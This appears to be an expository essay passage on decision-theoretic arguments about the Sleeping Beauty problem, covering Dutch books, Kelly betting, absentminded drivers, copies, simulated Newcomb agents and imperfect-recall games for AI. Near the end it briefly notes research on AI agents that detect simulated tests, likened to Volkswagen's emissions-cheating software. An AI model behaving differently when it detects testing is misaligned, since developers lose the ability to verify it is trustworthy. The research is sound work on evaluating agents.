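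The same thing happens in Conitzer's Dutch book with white, black and grey rooms. When Beauty wakes in the white room, she counts the money she would win by betting in the black room, but she has ruled out the one case in which betting there loses money, a black room on Monday followed by a grey one on Tuesday. Her choices in the two rooms don't have to be perfectly linked. With Conitzer's numbers, she takes the bet as long as taking it in the white room raises her credence that she also takes it in the black room by more than 1/3. Conitzer also gets the same loss without amnesia, using two psychological twins who share a bank account, one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black ones.

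An evidential decision theorist can avoid this problem by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in another. Tewolde and colleagues define EDT this way in their work on imperfect recall, so that a choice is evidence only about other choices in the same information set. They show that CDT with thirding and this version of EDT with a form of halfing count the same strategies as stable if no information set can occur twice in one run of a game. With this version of EDT, Beauty would press Left in the three-sided coin game.

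Conitzer considers this escape "highly unappealing". If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear. Conitzer can also stipulate that Beauty knows from a neurological examination that the colour of the room doesn't affect her decisions. It would then be odd for her to ignore what her choice in the white room suggests about her choice in the black one. An evidential decision theorist is especially poorly placed to recommend ignoring it, because she judges acts by what they are evidence for.

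### Maximising growth instead of the average

The proof concerns Beauty's average payout, which Abramowitz thinks is the wrong thing to maximise. In his version of the problem, she can bet any fraction of her wealth at even money on Sunday and again at each awakening. Staking everything on Tails every time maximises her average final wealth. She then has an even chance of ending up with eight times her money or nothing, an average of four times what she started with. But if she keeps repeating the experiment with this strategy, she will eventually go bankrupt.

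Suppose instead that she wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run. She stakes a fraction a on Tails on Sunday and a fraction b on Tails at each awakening. Over two experiments, one with Heads and one with Tails, her bets multiply her wealth by

(1 − a)(1 − b) × (1 + a)(1 + b)².

This is largest when a = 0 and b = 1/3. Under the Kelly criterion, John Kelly's 1956 rule for sizing bets, someone offered even money on an outcome with probability p should stake p − (1 − p) of her wealth. A stake of 1/3 therefore corresponds to a credence of 2/3 in Tails, the thirder's answer. Staking nothing on Sunday corresponds to a credence of 1/2.

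Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that she expects to increase her growth rate is safe from Dutch books, while a halfer is not. On Sunday, the halfer accepts a bet that doubles her wealth on Tails and costs her a third of it on Heads. At each awakening, she accepts another that increases her wealth by half on Heads and costs her a third of it on Tails. If the coin lands Tails, she ends up with 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/9 of her original wealth. If it lands Heads, she has 2/3 × 3/2 = 1, what she started with. Tiny adjustments to the terms make her prefer the awakening bets and turn the Heads result into a small loss. The example assumes that the halfer reasons causally, since an evidential halfer would count the Tails loss twice and refuse the awakening bets.

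The thirder does well again because the bets' effects on the logarithm of wealth add up. Maximising long-run growth means maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth. A bet that multiplies Beauty's wealth by some factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the logarithm of her wealth, whatever her other bets do. If we measure payouts this way, Abramowitz's game is additive and Conitzer's proof applies to it unchanged. This requires the stakes to be fractions of her wealth. With fixed stakes, losing 10 dollars lowers the logarithm of her wealth more if she has already lost 10, so the effects of her bets depend on one another.

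### What a halfer can still reply

Conitzer thinks his proof shows "some merit to being a thirder" but does not settle the question. A halfer might argue that once Beauty is awake, she should stop caring about her *ex ante* expected payout and instead maximise her payout according to her present beliefs. Conitzer expects that a committed halfer would rather accept that these two aims can conflict than give up other philosophical commitments.

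A halfer's credence in Heads, though, is still 1/2 when she wakes, so she can't attribute the gap to a change of mind about the coin. In the two-button game, she still thinks that always pressing Right would earn her 2 on average and always pressing Left only 1.5. Her better defence, which Schwarz gives in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, is that she controls only the present press, so her loss doesn't show that she values things inconsistently. But a causal thirder also controls only the present press, and she still earns 2. The halfer has to regard this as a convenient side effect of the thirder's credences, not as evidence that they are correct.

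Conitzer also cannot rule out that another natural class of games favours halfing, though he doubts that it would be as compelling. Bets that pay once per experiment are one candidate. The online essay *Beauty and the Bets* quotes and disputes a rule from the LessWrong wiki that Beauty should act as if the probability is 1/2 for such bets and 1/3 for bets that pay once per awakening.

A thirder does not always need to switch. Suppose Beauty can bet on Heads at every awakening, to win or lose 10, but only her Monday answer counts. This game is additive, because her Tuesday answer contributes nothing. The thirder correctly values the bet at 1/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 0. A halfer who divides her Tails credence equally between the two days values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/4 × 10 = 2.50, which is too high. Now suppose instead that the bet counts once if she accepts it at least once. The coordination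 problem then returns, and halfing does not solve it, because if she is sure that she accepts on the other day, she has nothing to lose by accepting now, however bad the odds and whatever her credence in Heads.

To make sure that rational choices reflect rational beliefs, Conitzer imagines a "myopic" Beauty who receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the near future. If she knew she would wake on both Monday and Tuesday but get chocolate only on Tuesday, she would hope today was Tuesday. In an additive game, she can ignore her other awakenings, even if her present choice is evidence about them, because they do not affect the chocolate she is about to get.

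Conitzer suspects that such a restricted case can teach us little more than the original problem. In the two-button game, a myopic halfer would press Left and expect 1.5 pieces of chocolate, while a myopic thirder would press Right and expect 1.33. Neither cares about the total, so we cannot use it to decide which of them is right. We could compare how much chocolate they get per awakening, but this would give every awakening equal weight, as thirders do but halfers do not.

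## Later results on randomising, shared goals and agents with many copies

In the non-additive games, Conitzer's assumption of Consistency in Other Rounds rules out a Beauty who decides by rolling a die. Economists had already studied forgetful agents who can randomise. With their method, a causal thirder can do well in both Three Awakenings and Shaw's Waking Game.

### Policies that no single awakening gains by leaving

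*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) introduced the absentminded driver problem that Schwarz discusses. In the paper's version, the driver gets 0 if she takes the first exit, 4 if she takes the second and 1 if she drives past both. If she has a 1/3 chance of turning off at each exit she reaches, her average payoff is 4/3, the highest that any policy can achieve.

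Suppose she follows this policy and comes to an exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so 3/5 of her arrivals are at the first. Taking the exit has an expected payoff of 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on and then returning to her policy has an expected payoff of 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the policy.

Here she treats her choice at the other exit as fixed, as CDT requires. If she instead assumed that the probability she chooses now will apply at both exits, she would choose 5/9 and average only about 1.19. Like Briggs's evidential thirder, she would count the second exit twice. Piccione and Rubinstein found both assumptions appealing and neither always valid, though they had no doubt that a driver who could commit herself in advance should choose 1/3.

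The driver's policy is stable in the following sense. A policy sets the probability of each action in each information set. It is stable if Beauty, whenever she wakes, cannot expect to gain by departing from it this once while she follows it at all other awakenings, including those she cannot tell apart from this one. Her beliefs come from a rule that Tewolde and colleagues call generalised thirding:

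credence in being at awakening v = probability of reaching v under the policy, divided by the expected number of awakenings in the same information set under the policy.

The rule depends on the agent's policy because an agent like the driver can affect which decisions she faces. Beauty cannot do this in the standard Sleeping Beauty problem, and the rule assigns each awakening a probability of 1/3.

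Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a halfer's rule, which splits the probability of each complete course of events equally among the awakenings in it. Three years before Elga's paper, they applied it to a game with the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. An agent with these beliefs accepts a bet that gains 1.10 at the single awakening after one outcome and loses 1 at each of the two awakenings after the other, so it loses 0.45 on average. The driver's policy of 1/3 is also unstable under this rule.

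Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every policy with the highest *ex ante* expected payout is stable for a causal thirder. If she makes an action slightly more likely throughout an information set, her *ex ante* expected payout changes at a rate equal to the value she gives to taking that action once, times the expected number of awakenings in the set. So if some action looked better to her on waking than the ones she was taking, a small shift towards it would raise her expected payout, which is impossible if her policy is already the best.

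The converse is false, because a policy can be stable when only a large change, or several changes at once, would improve it. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent earns 5 only if she chooses L at her first decision, R at a second that she cannot tell apart from the first, and X at a third. If she always chooses C, she earns nothing, but her policy is stable because no single departure would earn her the 5. She would average 1.25 if she chose L or R with equal probability at each of the first two decisions and X at the third.

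### Both games with a Beauty who can randomise

The following figures are a new calculation from the rules of the two games, not results from any of these papers. Suppose that in Three Awakenings Beauty presses Right with probability p each day. Pressing Right today still gains her 100 dollars unless she presses Right on exactly one of the other days, when it loses her 300. Her expected gain from pressing Right rather than Left is

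100(1 − p)² + 100p² − 300 × 2p(1 − p) = 100(1 − 8p + 8p²).

This is zero when p is about 0.146 or 0.854, so both policies are stable. The gain from pressing Right is 100 at both p = 0 and p = 1, so always pressing Right is also stable, but always pressing Left is not.

Without Shaw's ban on randomising, Beauty can press Left with probability q in the Waking Game. If she has the thirder's credences, her expected gain from pressing Left rather than Right is 240q(1 − q) − 20, which is zero when q is about 0.908 or 0.092.

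| Game | Policy | Stable for a causal thirder? | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Awakenings | Right with probability 0.146 | Yes | $221 |
| Three Awakenings | Always Left | No | $200 |
| Three Awakenings | Always Right | Yes | $100 |
| Three Awakenings | Right with probability 0.854 | Yes | $79 |
| Waking Game | Left with probability 0.908 | Yes | $252 |
| Waking Game | Always Left | No | $250 |
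| Waking Game | Always Right | Yes | $200 |
| Waking Game | Left with probability 0.092 | Yes | $198 |

The best policy in Three Awakenings works because Beauty presses Right exactly once about 32% of the time, which pays $300, and more than once only about 6% of the time. Under this policy she can no longer accept Consistency in Other Rounds, because she has a 25% chance of pressing different buttons on the other two days.

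In the Waking Game, the thirder's best stable policy earns about 2 dollars more than the causal halfer's policy of always pressing Left, so Shaw's game no longer clearly favours the halfer.

Randomising also weakens Conitzer's example of a false belief that earns more than the correct one. With the coin that lands Heads 99% of the time, a Beauty with the correct credence has a stable policy of pressing Right with a probability of about 0.145. This policy averages about 221 dollars, compared with 201 with the odds inverted. Conitzer writes that any credences that maximise the *ex ante* payout in this game are clearly incorrect. That is true if Beauty cannot randomise, but if she can, no policy averages more than the 221 dollars she can earn with the correct credence.

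The correct belief does not guarantee this result, because always pressing Right is still stable and averages 99 dollars. If Beauty expects herself always to press Right, she has no reason to do otherwise on any one day. Conitzer's warning therefore still holds in a narrower form, since correct credences about the coin never rule out the best policy, but a low payout may show only that Beauty expects the wrong stable policy of herself.

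The policy she ends up with then depends on how she arrives at it. Suppose she starts with some value of p in Three Awakenings and keeps shifting a little probability towards the button that looks better. She ends at 0.146 if she starts anywhere below 0.854, including at an even chance, and ends up always pressing Right if she starts above 0.854. An evidential halfer avoids the problem in both games. Her awakenings all belong to one information set, so she compares whole policies, and only the best one is stable for her. A causal thirder has this problem only in games that are not additive.

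### Copies that want different things

Beauty's awakenings have so far shared a single payout, but physically separate copies might not. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers a version without sleep, in which a machine creates one copy of Beauty if a fair coin lands Heads and two copies, in identical separate rooms, if it lands Tails. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 on Tails. The most a copy should pay depends on whose gains she cares about.

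| What each copy cares about | Value if every copy buys at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Total for all copies | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) | £2/3 |
| Average per copy | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) | £1/2 |
| Herself, defined by her psychology | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) | £1/2 |
| Herself, defined by her body | 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) | £2/3 |

The last two rows differ in how a copy counts a loss after Heads. A copy who identifies with her psychology always counts it, because she regards whichever copy the machine creates as herself. One who identifies with a particular body counts it only if that body exists, which happens half the time.

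Tails has a probability of 1/2 in every row, so the copies bet differently even though they agree about the coin. Armstrong uses only the coin's ordinary probability, the copies' goals and the fact that identical copies choose alike, so he avoids asking what credence a copy should have on waking. His anthropic decision theory extends this to agents who are not identical. Each agent acts on the belief that their choices are linked, which becomes true if both believe it. He offers the theory as a practical way to secure certain gains rather than as the only rational standard, and concedes that a causal decision theorist could object to the principle he needs for selfish copies.

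A causal thirder who cares about the copies' average will also pay up to £1/2, so that price need not support halfing. After Tails, her own purchase raises the average by only half of what she gains, so at a price of £x she values the coupon at 2/3 × (1 − x)/2 − 1/3 × x, which is zero when x = 1/2. A causal halfer with the same goal would pay at most £1/3, which is too little. If the copies care about their total, the thirder pays up to £2/3, which is again the right price. Conitzer's proof would lead one to expect the thirder to get both prices right, because both cases are additive games.

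If each copy cares only about herself, there may be no joint payout to settle the matter. A causal thirder would pay up to £2/3 for her own coupon. A causal halfer would pay £1/2, as would Armstrong's copies who define themselves by their psychology. Conitzer reached the same impasse with the myopic Beauty and her chocolate.

### An agent that might be the predictor's simulation

A copy might also exist only inside someone else's prediction. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal decision theorist normally takes both boxes, because her choice cannot change what is in them.

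Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop an older suggestion that she might be wrong about where she is. If the predictor works by simulating her, she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her 1,000 dollars. At even credence, taking one box is better by

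0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

She then takes one box for purely causal reasons.

Halfers and thirders disagree again if the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues suppose that it tosses a fair coin, fills the box at random after Heads, and simulates the agent after Tails. The agent therefore decides once after Heads and twice after Tails, like Beauty. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. Both take one box, but they would choose differently if the transparent box held more money. With 400,000 dollars in it, taking one box averages 750,000 dollars and taking both averages 650,000. The thirder still takes one box, since 1/3 × 1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × 400,000. The halfer takes both, since 1/4 × 1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × 400,000.

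Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to cases where another party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If that dependence is smooth enough to have a slope everywhere, they can construct self-locating beliefs that make the best *ex ante* policy stable under CDT. Bad policies can also be stable. In one example, a prisoner chooses whether to cooperate with a twin who reasons much as she does, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is stable even though it is her worst possible policy.

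The method can fail when the other party's behaviour depends discontinuously on the agent's policy, so that a tiny change in the policy can make the behaviour jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems of this kind, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes the best policy stable under CDT. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the theory has the agent give some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being someone who could not exist under her policy.

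Cooper and colleagues work in the opposite direction from the attempt to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem with bets. They start with a good policy, look for beliefs that would justify it, and find infinitely many. For instance, if the predictor ran a second simulation and ignored the result, a thirder's credence that she is simulated would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, but the same policies would be stable. So even if an agent chooses perfectly, we can't infer one correct self-locating belief from her choices.

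### Programs that run many times

Conitzer does not discuss AI in the 2015 paper. Tewolde and colleagues argued in 2023 that imperfect recall suits AI agents well, even though computers have reliable memories. Many users may run the same program at once, and no instance has access to what the others have seen or done. Developers may also want a program to forget. A driving assistant that takes over after a serious mistake has to judge the driver's skill, but may not be allowed to store information about the driver.

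Randomising can be useful here too. Tewolde and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones and cannot contact its developers until the next day. If every instance followed the same fixed rule, all users would see the same content and the developers would learn little. The developers would learn more if each instance chose at random.

The *ex ante* standard is easier to defend for such programs than for Beauty. Developers choose one policy before any instance runs, and if they care about the combined results, they should maximise the average total. They never wake up inside the experiment, so a halfer can't object, as with Beauty, that they should stop caring about this average on waking. They can also choose the policy without deciding what any one instance should believe. But if instances work for different users with different interests, the developers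 first have to decide whose gains to add together, as Armstrong's copies do.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes another case, in which developers test an agent in simulation to check that it will be trustworthy in the real world. The agent must later act without knowing how it acted in the test. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that such tests work only if the agent cannot tell them from real use. It compares an agent that can tell the difference to the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests.

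A game with several players may have no Nash equilibrium if players are forgetful. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by switching alone. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a footballer who chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and has to choose the same side again to get a shot in. If she is predictable, the goalkeeper can block her, but if she picks at random each time, she often fails to match her first choice. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's test to several players and show that policies that pass it always exist.

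Finding the best policy is hard even for one agent, so the 2026 study compares methods for finding stable ones. It provides the first benchmarks for decisions under imperfect recall, with 61 problems that include tests in simulation and decisions under privacy rules. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy could solve only tiny problems. A family of methods called regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, found stable policies faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. Its policies performed at least as well, and often better.
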